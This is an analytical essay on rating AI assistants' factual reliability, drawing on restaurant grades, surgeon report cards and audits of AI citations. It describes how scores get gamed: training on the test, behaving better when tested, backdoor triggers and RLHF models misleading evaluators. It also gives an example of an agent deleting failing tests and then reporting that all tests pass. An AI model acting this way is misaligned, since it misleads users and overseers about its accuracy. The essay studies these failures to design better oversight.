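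Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* studied the revenue of 13,544 of these restaurants. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003.

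Customers evidently saw the grades and cared about them, and restaurants responded. But that doesn't prove the kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors could have started grading more generously. Jin and Leslie's main evidence against this was that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent.

That finding has not held up well. Using many more years of data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Hospital admissions were already falling as the outbreak ended. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

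Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but accepted that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but anyone defending the grades would need the same explanation if the grades had done nothing for health. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, which still stand.

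A rating of assistants could have the same problem. If scores rise after publication, the assistants may have improved, or their developers may have learned what earns a high score. To tell which, the rater would need a second measure that nobody is trying to improve, such as the error rate in a random sample of real conversations.

Grades also have to mean the same thing everywhere. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for its grades to be reliable.

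### Surgeons' report cards

Patients choosing a heart surgeon have far more at stake than diners, but they seem to use ratings less. Since 1992, Pennsylvania has published a guide to death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Schneider and Epstein (1998), in *Use of Public Performance Reports*, telephoned heart surgery patients there. Only 12 percent had known about the guide before their operation. Fewer than 1 percent both knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had mattered much to their choice.

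A more recent survey of 494 people in South Korea, *The effect of public reporting of acute myocardial infarction*, found that 61 percent knew little or nothing about the official hospital ratings. Sixty-three percent said they would go to a nearby hospital if they had a heart attack, and only 10 percent said they would go to a well-rated one. Getting to a hospital quickly is sensible during a heart attack, though, so the second result is weak evidence about how people use ratings.

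Bad ratings seem to have more effect than good ones. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues (2010), in *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?*, found that Pennsylvania surgeons with a poor rating or no rating lost patients, while a good rating made no difference. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that after the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, users' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages lowered those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another.

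The window cards and the Yelp warnings reached people while they were deciding where to eat, whereas patients had to look for the surgeons' guide. A rating of assistants would therefore probably have more effect as a warning in an app store than as a league table on the rater's website. Developers have little reason to display a bad grade. In Los Angeles, the cards improved hygiene nearly as much where restaurants could choose whether to display them, but Jin and Leslie point out that those restaurants may have expected the rule to become compulsory.

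Surgeons responded to the report cards even though patients mostly ignored them. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality when Motivation is Intrinsic*, found that surgeons' response to learning how they compared with others was four times as large as their response to the prospect of profit. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the adjusted death rates fell significantly.

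This suggests that a rating could work without many readers, if engineers at AI companies don't want their assistant to come last. But the surgeons responded to information that was new to them, while developers already run many tests on their own models. Developers would learn something new from an outside rating mainly where it covers questions they don't test or compares their models with competitors' on equal terms.

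The report cards may also have harmed patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) studied all older Americans at risk of heart surgery, including those who never had an operation, in *Is More Information Better?* They found that the report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led doctors and hospitals to select their patients, and that health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. One benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals (NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*), but Dranove and colleagues judged the overall effect harmful, at least in the short run.

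The results from Dranove and colleagues and from Kolstad can both be right. A surgeon's score counts only the patients he operates on, so it can improve while the patients he turns away do worse. An assistant's error rate per answer has the same flaw, because it leaves out people who asked a question and got no answer.

### Do people choose assistants by accuracy?

People say they want accuracy, but a user who can't tell whether an answer is true has to judge it by something else. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 British adults for Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, 43 percent said they would be more likely to trust the use of AI in news if someone fact-checked the results.

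Users can judge whether an assistant agrees with them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that the users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Many people complained publicly after the release. Users do notice extreme flattery, then, but milder flattery may simply make an assistant more popular.

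Users also choose assistants based on price, speed and habit, or use whatever their employer provides. A business that buys an assistant for thousands of employees has more reason to study a rating, and is better able to understand it, than a student using a free assistant. If ratings affect choices, they may do so mainly through such buyers.

A developer might still react to a small loss. Suppose that a company earns $10 billion a year from its assistant, that 10 percent of this revenue comes from customers who see a bad rating, and that 5 percent of those customers leave. The company loses 0.5 percent of its revenue, or $50 million a year, which would pay for a lot of fact-checking. But if a more cautious assistant agrees with customers less and so drives away 1 percent of all customers, the company loses $100 million and is better off ignoring the rating.

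### Does it pay to admit errors?

A developer that corrects its errors openly draws attention to them, but some evidence from science suggests that this may not hurt its reputation. In 2013, the economist Susan Feng Lu and colleagues reported that after a journal retracted a paper, other scientists cited the authors' earlier work less, unless the authors had reported the error themselves. Scientists may be rewarding honesty, or they may only be punishing fraud, since self-reported errors are usually innocent mistakes while other retractions include cases of fraud.

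In an experiment published in 2023, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust in the news outlet that issued them. If the same is true of AI assistants, a company that openly corrects an error could lose customers to a competitor that makes more errors but doesn't admit them.

An outside rating can change this calculation by making silence riskier. Suppose admitting an error does a company an amount of harm A, and having somebody else expose it does harm E. The company does better to admit the error when the chance of exposure is greater than A / E. If exposure is five times as harmful as admission, that threshold is 20 percent. When conversations are private and there is no rater, the chance that a typical error will be exposed is probably far lower.

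The rating must not treat corrections as faults. Suppose two assistants have each made 100 errors, and one company acknowledges 80 of them while the other acknowledges 5. Anyone who counts entries in the companies' error registers will conclude that the first assistant is 16 times worse. The rater should use the registers only to see what share of independently found errors each company has acknowledged, so that volunteering an error never lowers a company's score. A company should not earn points for each correction either, because it could then raise its score by correcting trivial slips.

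NewsGuard rates news sites on both accuracy and error correction, combining them with other criteria in a score out of 100. A site passes or fails each criterion. It gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false or egregiously misleading content, and 12.5 for having effective practices for correcting errors. NewsGuard therefore gives nearly twice as much weight to avoiding repeated falsehoods as to correcting errors. A site that fails both criteria but meets all the others scores 65.5.

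A pass-or-fail grade is too crude for comparing assistants, since all of them make some errors and correct some. Estimating how many false answers users receive would be better. Suppose assistant X makes 30 different errors and stops repeating each one 10 days after the rater confirms it, while assistant Y makes 20 and takes 60 days. If each error reaches 100 users a day, after confirmation X gives 30 × 100 × 10, or 30,000, false answers, and Y gives 20 × 100 × 60, or 120,000, which is four times as many.

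But errors also do harm before anyone confirms them. If each error had already been reaching users for 100 days, the totals would be 330,000 for X and 320,000 for Y, and Y would be slightly better. The longer errors go unnoticed, the more avoiding them matters compared with correcting them quickly, so a rater should have some idea of how long errors typically last before setting the weights.

### Can a reputation bind something whose parts can change?

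A reputation also has to belong to someone or something. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue in *Dissociative Identity* (2026) that it cannot belong to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as booking travel or managing money. They start from what makes reputation work between people. The person has to persist, so that past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and others have to see and remember what the person did. A bad reputation has to harm the person, and starting again under a new name has to be difficult.

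According to Hu and colleagues, agents fail these tests because an agent is a collection of replaceable parts. Its operator can change the model, instructions, tools or stored memory while keeping the same name. The model doesn't learn from a bad rating, because it doesn't change while in use. Anyone can also run thousands of copies. Hu and colleagues compare giving such an agent a reputation to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, whose behaviour may change completely from one encounter to the next.

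They describe three ways to game a reputation. An operator can earn a good reputation with one model and then substitute a cheaper one. It can also abandon an agent with a bad reputation and start a new one. Finally, someone can copy a trusted agent's behaviour, change it, and profit from the resemblance. They warn that a score could make things worse, because users might trust it and stop holding the operator responsible. They prefer restricting agents in advance and monitoring them while they work.

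One reply is that the reputation should belong to the company, which persists and has money to lose. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with an identifiable operator, but object that it will fail as agents hire other agents, and fail completely for agents that nobody owns. They may be right, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have owners, so the argument that sanctions would hurt nobody is weak for assistants like these.

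The objection about prediction is stronger, because holding OpenAI responsible for last year's ChatGPT doesn't tell anyone how accurate today's version is. Hu and colleagues suggest tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so that any change resets its reputation. If this rule were applied strictly, an assistant that changes every few weeks would have almost no record, and a company could erase a bad record by making a small change.

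A compromise is to keep a separate record for each dated version, but to start each new version from the developer's earlier results. Suppose the previous version got 6 percent of its claims wrong, and the rater counts this as 200 checked claims from the new version, with 12 errors. If the rater then checks 100 claims from the new version and finds 2 errors, its estimate is (12 + 2) / (200 + 100), or 4.7 percent. After 2,000 claims with 40 errors, the estimate is 52 / 2,200, or 2.4 percent, and the old version's record hardly affects it. The rater can choose the starting weight, here 200 claims, by checking how well the error rates of earlier versions predicted those of their successors.

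This still depends on knowing when the assistant has changed. Developers don't announce every update, so the rater would have to repeat a fixed set of questions and investigate sudden shifts in the answers. The rater could also require developers to report changes, and mark a record as unreliable if it detects an unreported one.

Small companies that build products on someone else's model are harder to rate. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents used one of three model families, so two products with different records may use the same model. The record should belong to the company that runs the product, because that company chooses the instructions and tools. But a small company with a bad record can close and reopen under another name far more easily than Google can.

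Economists have shown that when changing names is free, buyers must either distrust every newcomer or let cheats return under new names. Pennsylvania's patients apparently distrusted newcomers, since unrated surgeons lost patients along with poorly rated ones. Requiring a deposit from new companies would also discourage them from changing names. Both distrust and deposits would burden honest newcomers.

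### What the record should be made of

A track record can come from checking an assistant's statements or from asking users to rate the assistant. User ratings are easy to collect, and they cover things a fact-checker can't judge, such as whether an explanation was clear. But people with strong feelings are more likely to leave a rating, and a user who believed a false answer may give it five stars.

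User ratings also tend to drift upwards. On Airbnb, about 95 percent of listings have close to the top score, and Hu and colleagues cite research that attributes much of the rise in online ratings to laxer standards, not better service. Ratings can still be useful, since eBay sellers with good histories can charge more for the same goods. But eBay buyers find out whether the parcel arrived, while users of an AI assistant may not find out whether its answer was correct. User reports are therefore better as leads for a fact-checker than as a score for factual accuracy.

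Readers have no reason to trust a record of checked claims unless they can easily understand it. "38 of 1,000 claims were false" is clearer than "reliability 7.3", even if a score from a complicated formula would predict future errors slightly better.

Combining subjects into one error rate can also mislead people who ask mostly about one of them. Suppose assistant A gets 2 percent of its health claims and 10 percent of its legal claims wrong, while B gets 5 percent of its health claims and 4 percent of its legal claims wrong. If the two subjects count equally, A's overall error rate is 6 percent and B's is 4.5 percent, so B looks better. But for someone who asks about health four times out of five and about law the rest of the time, the rates are 3.6 percent for A and 4.8 percent for B, so A is the better choice.

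Leslie made the same point about health insurers. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a standard grade would mean different things to customers who wanted low prices and those who wanted the best care. He also expected insurers to try to raise their grades even if the criteria weren't ideal. For hospitals, *The elicitation of patient and physician preferences for calculating consumer-based composite measures* discusses summary scores weighted by what the people using them care about. An AI rating could likewise let readers choose how much weight each subject gets, but not which facts count as true.

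Reporting error rates by subject takes a lot of data. If an assistant's error rate is 5 percent, a rater needs about 1,800 independent claims to measure it to within one percentage point. For 20 subjects, that comes to about 36,000 claims per assistant. A rater with less money could report only the subjects where errors do the most damage, and state how many claims it checked in each and how strictly it checked them.

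A more ambitious proposal would let assistants earn a reputation for being right when most people are wrong. *Trust via Reputation of Conviction* (Iyengar, 2026) defines a source's "conviction" as the extent to which independent judges agree with it after seeing its evidence. Iyengar defines correctness differently, as agreement with what the judges would have concluded without the source. Reputation is a weighted average over many claims.

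Suppose an assistant says that a widely quoted statistic is wrong and shows the mistake in the calculation. A grader with an old answer key would mark the assistant wrong. Under Iyengar's definition, the assistant gets credit if independent experts check the calculation and agree. It would get no credit for merely contradicting the consensus, because that gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

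The main difficulty is that experts may take years to agree, and by then the developer will have replaced the assistant. Iyengar also acknowledges that a consensus can be wrong if everyone's methods share a bias. A rater could use a limited version of the idea by letting developers appeal a verdict with evidence, and crediting the assistant if independent experts accept the appeal. That would protect some correct but unpopular answers, although a rich company could afford far more appeals than a small one.

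### Scoring well without being reliable

Even if the first three premises hold, developers may find it cheaper to raise the score than to reduce errors. Three ways of doing this exploit the scoring rules:

| Tactic | Defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Making vague claims, such as "sales rose strongly" | Count a vague reply to a specific question as no answer | Graders must judge how precise the answer could have been |
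| Declining questions it could answer | Publish accuracy over all questions, including the declined ones | Cautious assistants come under pressure to guess |
| Adding trivial truths | Decide in advance which facts the answer needs, and give credit only for those | People must prepare a list for every question |

Declining questions needlessly is the closest parallel to surgeons turning away sick patients. Suppose an assistant would correctly answer 98 percent of 600 easy questions and 70 percent of 400 hard ones. If it answers everything, it makes 132 errors, so 13.2 percent of its answers are wrong. If it declines all the hard questions, only 2 percent of its answers are wrong, but 280 people don't get a right answer it could have given.

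A net score that subtracts one point per error exposes this, since it falls from 73.6 to 57.6 when the assistant declines the hard questions. With a penalty of three points, the score rises from 47.2 to 55.2. If an error on these questions really does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the assistant is right to decline. The rater therefore has to decide on the penalty before calling an abstention needless.

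*Training on the test* is harder to detect from the answers alone, because an assistant that has memorized the answer key gives the same answers as one that knows the subject. The usual defence is to keep most of the questions private, as Artificial Analysis does. But when a rater sends its private questions to an assistant, they reach the developer's servers, and the rater has to trust the developer not to keep them for training. Contracts can forbid the developer from doing so, though breaches would be hard to prove.

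Writing new questions for each round is safer but costs more, and the rater still has to repeat some old ones to keep scores comparable. The rater can publish each set after use so that outsiders can check the grading. A developer can still put all its effort into the subjects the rater covers and neglect claims that nobody checks.

An assistant can *behave better when tested* whether or not its developer intends it. A company could recognize the rater's account and give it a more careful version, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. A model could also learn to recognize test questions by their style. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and the hidden behaviour survived training meant to remove it. Those experiments show that a model can behave this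 way, but they don't establish whether commercial assistants do.

The best defence against gaming is to test secretly, through ordinary accounts and with questions worded like those of real users. The rater could randomly divide its questions between an open test and a secret one. If it checked 2,000 independent claims in each and found error rates of 4 percent in the open test and 7 percent in the secret one, the 3-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. Secret testing is slow, may break the company's terms of use, and makes it harder for the company to reproduce and challenge a result.

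*Submitting only the best variant* inflates a score even if nobody cheats on any question. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 50, and chance typically moves a measured score by 2 points. The best of the 27 will score about 54 on average. If the developer publishes only that result, the published score will be about four points too high on average.

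Meta did something like this in 2025, when it entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Meta released a different version to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of the ranking, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release.

A rater can prevent this by testing only the public version and choosing when to test it. A rater that also offers private tests before release should publish how many variants each developer tried and retest the chosen one on new questions. But the rating then arrives days or weeks after the launch, when many people have already chosen an assistant based on the developer's own figures.

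## Claims that the user cannot verify

Customers may never find out how good some services are, even after paying for them. Economists call these credence goods, a term that Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Repairs and medical care are the usual examples. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains how the term extended an older classification, which covered goods that buyers already know, such as petrol, goods they can inspect before paying, such as clothes, and goods they learn about by using them, such as wine.

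Winand Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) gives examples in which the result doesn't show whether an expert acted correctly. If a garage replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A patient whose surgeon removed a healthy appendix is also just as well afterwards as if it had been diseased. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt soon after a check-up even if it was healthy when the dentist examined it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that customers go on worrying after they have paid the bill.

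Users can find out whether some of an assistant's answers are true by relying on them, but not others. Someone who gets the wrong opening hours for a shop will find out when they arrive. But someone who hears that a mole is harmless may feel well for years whether or not the answer was right. That answer is a credence claim, meaning that the user can't judge whether it is true even after relying on it.

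A dermatologist could judge a claim about skin that most users can't verify, so the same sentence can be a credence claim for one user and a checkable claim for another. A rater can often check claims that the user can't.

### Who could check

| Who could check the claim | Example | What a rater can do |
|---|---|---|
| An expert, but not the user | "Your lease allows one rent increase a year" | Have experts grade a sample |
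| Someone with private records | "Your insurance will cover the operation" | Invent a customer whose records it knows |
| Nobody until a later date | "Mortgage rates will fall by spring" | Store the claim and score it later |
| Someone with the logs | "I ran the tests and they all passed" | Run the agent on its own computer and keep the logs |
| Nobody yet | A new 200-page proof | Ask for a version that a program can check, or wait |

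A public rating helps most with claims that only an expert can check, since one panel of lawyers or pharmacists can check them for millions of users. It helps least with claims about private records. A rater can test whether an assistant reads an invented insurance policy correctly, but a customer can't tell from the result whether the assistant has read her own policy correctly.

### How often users look at the sources

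Many assistants give links with their answers, so users could check more than they do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary on 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 percent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15 percent of visits.

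Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data further in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The gap remained after they controlled for the length and form of the search and for differences between users, though they caution that they can't show the summaries caused it. Someone who wants to know how long a film lasts has little reason to open a source, so a rate of 1 percent doesn't mean that people are careless.

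People seem to open few sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12 percent. The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with some assistants whose references the researchers had rated as poor. Twelve students are too few for a reliable estimate. Changing how sources are displayed may not lead people to open many more of them. *Seeing to Think* (2026) compared several displays, and with each one participants opened a source's full text less than once per round.

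Clicks on citations miss some checking, because people also look elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help and could search the web. Only 1 percent of the pages they opened, excluding other AI tools, were ones the chatbot had linked to. Surveys also give higher figures for clicking than browsing data does. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports an Ipsos survey for British publishers in which one in four ChatGPT users said they clicked through to links. The two kinds of figure are compatible, since someone who clicks once in a hundred answers can truthfully say that they click.

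### What training on approval can do

A user who doesn't check an answer has to go by how convincing it sounds. So do many of the people whose ratings developers use to train models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what this does to a model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for such training.)

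In the main task, a model received a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one answer and argued for it. Evaluators, who could also see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, the model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers compared each model before and after training it on a reward that imitated human judgement.

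| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, reward based on general votes for chatbot answers | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. The evaluators did make an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

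The trained model learned to invent more believable evidence, such as statistics, and to stick to one line of argument. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27 percent of the full set of tests, but not the earlier model's, which passed 58 percent.

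These were small models from 2023, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words, so the percentages don't measure how often current assistants mislead people. Developers also now train models heavily on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the result. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this should help. When they rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers fooled evaluators far less often.

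But rewarding correctness requires a way to check it, which is hardest to find for credence claims. Human approval will often be the easiest signal to get for these claims, but it still has the same weakness. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) cites a 2026 *Science* study of 11 leading models in which flattering exchanges increased users' trust in the model. The study covered social situations, so it is only indirect evidence about factual answers.

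### Citations

A citation can let the user check a claim they otherwise could not verify. For this to work, the cited page has to exist, support the claim and be accurate, and the user has to open it.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of an article excerpt. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

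The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that the Tow Center found AI tools wrong on more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries. ChatGPT Search, the only tool to answer all 200 of its queries, was completely right on 28 percent and completely wrong on 57 percent. Perplexity did best but was wrong on 37 percent. The Tow Center also found that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, and that a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company didn't guarantee correct citations.

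Those tools are now out of date, and tracing an excerpt isn't the same task as supporting a claim. The audit by Just Facts, whose 100 political questions came up earlier, is more recent and more relevant. It used paid versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Issues & Insights republished the group's own account, which sorts the 419 links as follows (the first number is what remains after subtracting the others):

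| What Just Facts found | Links |
|---|---|
| A valid page that supports the answer | 192 |
| No such page | 104 |
| A page that doesn't answer the question | 77 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 18 |
| A page that says the opposite | 15 |
| A page that is demonstrably false | 13 |

Only 46 percent of the assistants' links were valid, with rates from 32 percent for Grok to 57 percent for ChatGPT. Just Facts graded the links itself, and readers who distrust its politics may reject its verdict on the 13 "false" pages, but counting those as valid would raise the figure only to 49 percent. Of the 104 missing pages, 86 did not appear in Google or the Internet Archive, so the assistants had probably invented them. The other 18 may have been real pages that have since disappeared.

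The same assistants answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly, so a bad link doesn't mean that the claim is false. Just Facts suspects that the assistants often got their answers from somewhere other than the pages they listed. A good link doesn't prove the claim either. According to The Straits Times, Forum AI said that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors.

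Just Facts told the assistants to list their sources, which might encourage them to make some up. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of citations in answers about mental health, asks each question twice, once as written and once with "List your Sources." added. A public rating should do the same, because most users never ask for sources.

### Spot checks by experts

Experts can judge many claims that users can't, but they only have time to judge a sample. Their verdicts give the error rate for a type of question, but a user who asked about a lease still doesn't know whether the answer they got is wrong.

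Rare errors are easy to miss. If 1 percent of an assistant's answers about leases are dangerously wrong, a lawyer who reads 100 of them has a 37 percent chance of finding no such error (0.99 to the power of 100). To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the lawyer would have to read about 300 answers, or about 500 if the lawyer notices only six in ten of the dangerous errors.

The experiment on approval is a reason to worry about those unnoticed errors. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers could be fooled in the same way as their evaluators. One precaution is to have experts work out their own answer before they see the assistant's, so that its argument can't influence them. They also need enough time, and the reference answers in that experiment came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

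### Waiting for the outcome

When a claim is about the future, the rater can record the assistant's stated probability and score it once the outcome is known, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. Nothing the assistant says afterward changes the score. Over many forecasts, the rater can tell whether the assistant is calibrated.

Checking whether an assistant is overconfident takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated assistant makes 20 independent forecasts at 90 percent confidence, 18 should come true on average, but there is a 13 percent chance that 16 or fewer will. If only 160 of 200 such forecasts came true, that would be very strong evidence of overconfidence, but the developer may have replaced the assistant before 200 forecasts resolve. A rater who needs results quickly will prefer questions that resolve within weeks, and skill at those may not carry over to questions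 about the next decade.

Some claims about the future can never be checked. If an assistant says "You would be worse off with the other mortgage," the user can't verify it, because they will only see how the mortgage they chose turns out. A forecast can also change its own outcome. If a warning that a bridge is unsafe leads the owner to repair it, the bridge stands, and a simple scoring rule would count the warning as an error.

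### Comparing an agent's report with its logs

An agent that works alone for an hour usually ends with a summary of what it did. The user may have seen none of the work, but the software that runs the agent can log every command and its result. A rater can split the summary into claims and look for the log entry that matches each one.

Issues & Insights gives an example of why checking the record is better than asking the assistant. ChatGPT and Grok display temporary text while they work on an answer, and Just Facts noticed its own name in it. Both assistants denied this, though ChatGPT eventually admitted it and reproduced the text. In a later test, Grok denied displaying any such text until Just Facts showed it a screenshot. Grok may have been guessing about its own behaviour, as with its suspension from X.

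Checking each claim against the log isn't always enough. An agent might report, "I fixed the bug, and all the tests pass," when the log shows that it ran 30 tests, two failed, and it deleted those two and reran the other 28. Its statement about the tests is literally true, so the rater would catch the problem only by reading the log for important actions that the summary leaves out.

A log that the agent can't edit shows what the agent did, but not whether the work is good, since a faulty program can pass weak tests. Logs from real work are also private, because they contain customers' files. A public rater can instead set its own tasks and publish how many false or misleading reports each agent makes per hundred tasks. A company that uses agents can check their reports against its own logs, and has a strong reason to, since it will act on those reports.

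### Formal proof

In mathematics, a program can sometimes do all the checking. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. A specialist may need weeks to check a single long proof, so checking all the unformalized ones could take years. Until then, a reader should treat a manuscript without a machine-checked proof as a promising claim.

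A machine-checked proof still needs some human review, because the program can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the English one. "Every even number that is also odd is divisible by 7" has a valid proof because no such numbers exist. A mistake in translating a real theorem can make it just as empty, and is much harder to notice. An expert has to read the definitions and the final statement and make sure that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which is far less work than reading 200 pages of argument.

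The method doesn't work for most of what people ask assistants. A program can confirm that a tax bill follows from a given income and set of rules, but not that the income figure is right or that the rules are this year's.

### Agreement

When nobody can check a claim directly, a rater can still look for disagreement, most simply by asking the same assistant several times. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. An assistant can also check its own answers this way, as in the double-checking method that improved GPT-5's net score on SimpleQA. A 2025 study by Desheng Hu and others, cited by Chapekis and colleagues, found that Google's AI summaries about pregnancy and baby care gave inconsistent information, which a parent can notice without medical training.

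Probabilities allow a stricter test. If an assistant gives a bill a 40 percent chance of passing by June and a 30 percent chance of passing by December, it has made a mistake, because a bill that passes by June has also passed by December. The rater can identify this mistake without waiting for either date. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence of accuracy than contradictions are of error, since an assistant that has learned a falsehood can repeat it consistently.

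Comparing several informants gets around this if they don't share the falsehood. Economists have designed payment schemes, known as peer prediction, that reward people for agreeing with each other when nobody knows the truth. Paying for simple agreement would fail, because everyone could say "true" every time and collect the full reward. One solution is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway:

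score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims

Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and two informants each judge 90 percent of them correctly, making their mistakes independently. They agree on the same claim when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of the time. One informant's verdict on one claim matches the other's verdict on a different claim half the time. Their score is the difference between these two rates, 0.82 − 0.50, or 0.32. If both informants always say "true", both rates are 100 percent, so they score zero.

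The scheme depends on the informants being independent. If both copy a website that gets 20 percent of the claims wrong, with half the errors in each direction, they will agree on every claim but match only half the time on different claims, so their score is 0.50. They get a higher reward than the two honest informants despite being less accurate.

Language models are likely to make the same mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text and they often search the same web. A rater could choose models from different companies, give them different evidence, and test them on claims with known answers to see how often their errors coincide. If most do, five models that agree provide little more evidence than one. Disagreement would still help the rater decide which claims to send to an expert.

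### A patient's question

A patient takes ramipril for high blood pressure, and her doctor has just prescribed spironolactone as well. She asks an assistant whether she can take both. It replies, "Yes. Doctors often prescribe these together, and the combination is safe for you."

The statement about doctors is true. But both medicines can raise potassium in the blood, and too much can dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm, so doctors who prescribe the two together order blood tests. Whether the combination is safe for this patient depends on her kidney function and potassium level, which the assistant hasn't seen. High potassium often causes no symptoms, so feeling well after a week wouldn't show her that the answer was right.

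*Citations.* The assistant links to a real guideline that recommends the two medicines together for some patients with heart failure. The link supports the statement about doctors but contains no information about her. She may well look further, since The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* reports that people read AI answers about health and money more thoroughly than those about shopping coupons. It also reports that users opened a second source in 38 percent of sessions with an AI answer, but often went to Reddit, YouTube or other forums. The leaflet in the medicine box would be more useful to her because it includes a warning about potassium, though it can't show her own level.

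*Expert spot checks.* A panel of pharmacists could grade a few hundred answers about drug combinations and would probably mark "safe for you" as an error. The *BMJ Open* audit of models from early 2025 suggests what such a panel might find. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, the researchers put 50 medical questions to each of five chatbots. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test* reports that about half the answers were problematic, 19.6 percent were highly problematic, and the chatbots refused only two of the 250 requests. The questions covered subjects such as cancer and nutrition, so the patient can't apply the figures to her own question, but they would be a good reason for her to ask a pharmacist.

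The assistant could restate its claim as a prediction, such as a 90 percent chance that the user's potassium will be in the normal range in two weeks. A blood test would show whether it was, and a rater with access to thousands of such predictions and results could judge how accurate the assistant's probabilities were. But the user no longer needs the prediction once she has her test result.

If the assistant had claimed to have checked her medical record, a log could show whether it opened the record and which result it read. But if that result was a normal potassium level from two years ago, the claim would be true and the conclusion would still be unsafe.

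A program could formally prove that the advice follows from a rule, for example that nobody should start spironolactone if their potassium is above a certain level. But it would have to assume that the rule and the blood result are correct, and the user is unsure about both.

The user could check the assistant's consistency by asking again in different words. If it now says that she needs a blood test first, she learns that its confidence in the first answer was unjustified, but she learns almost nothing if it repeats "safe for you" ten times.

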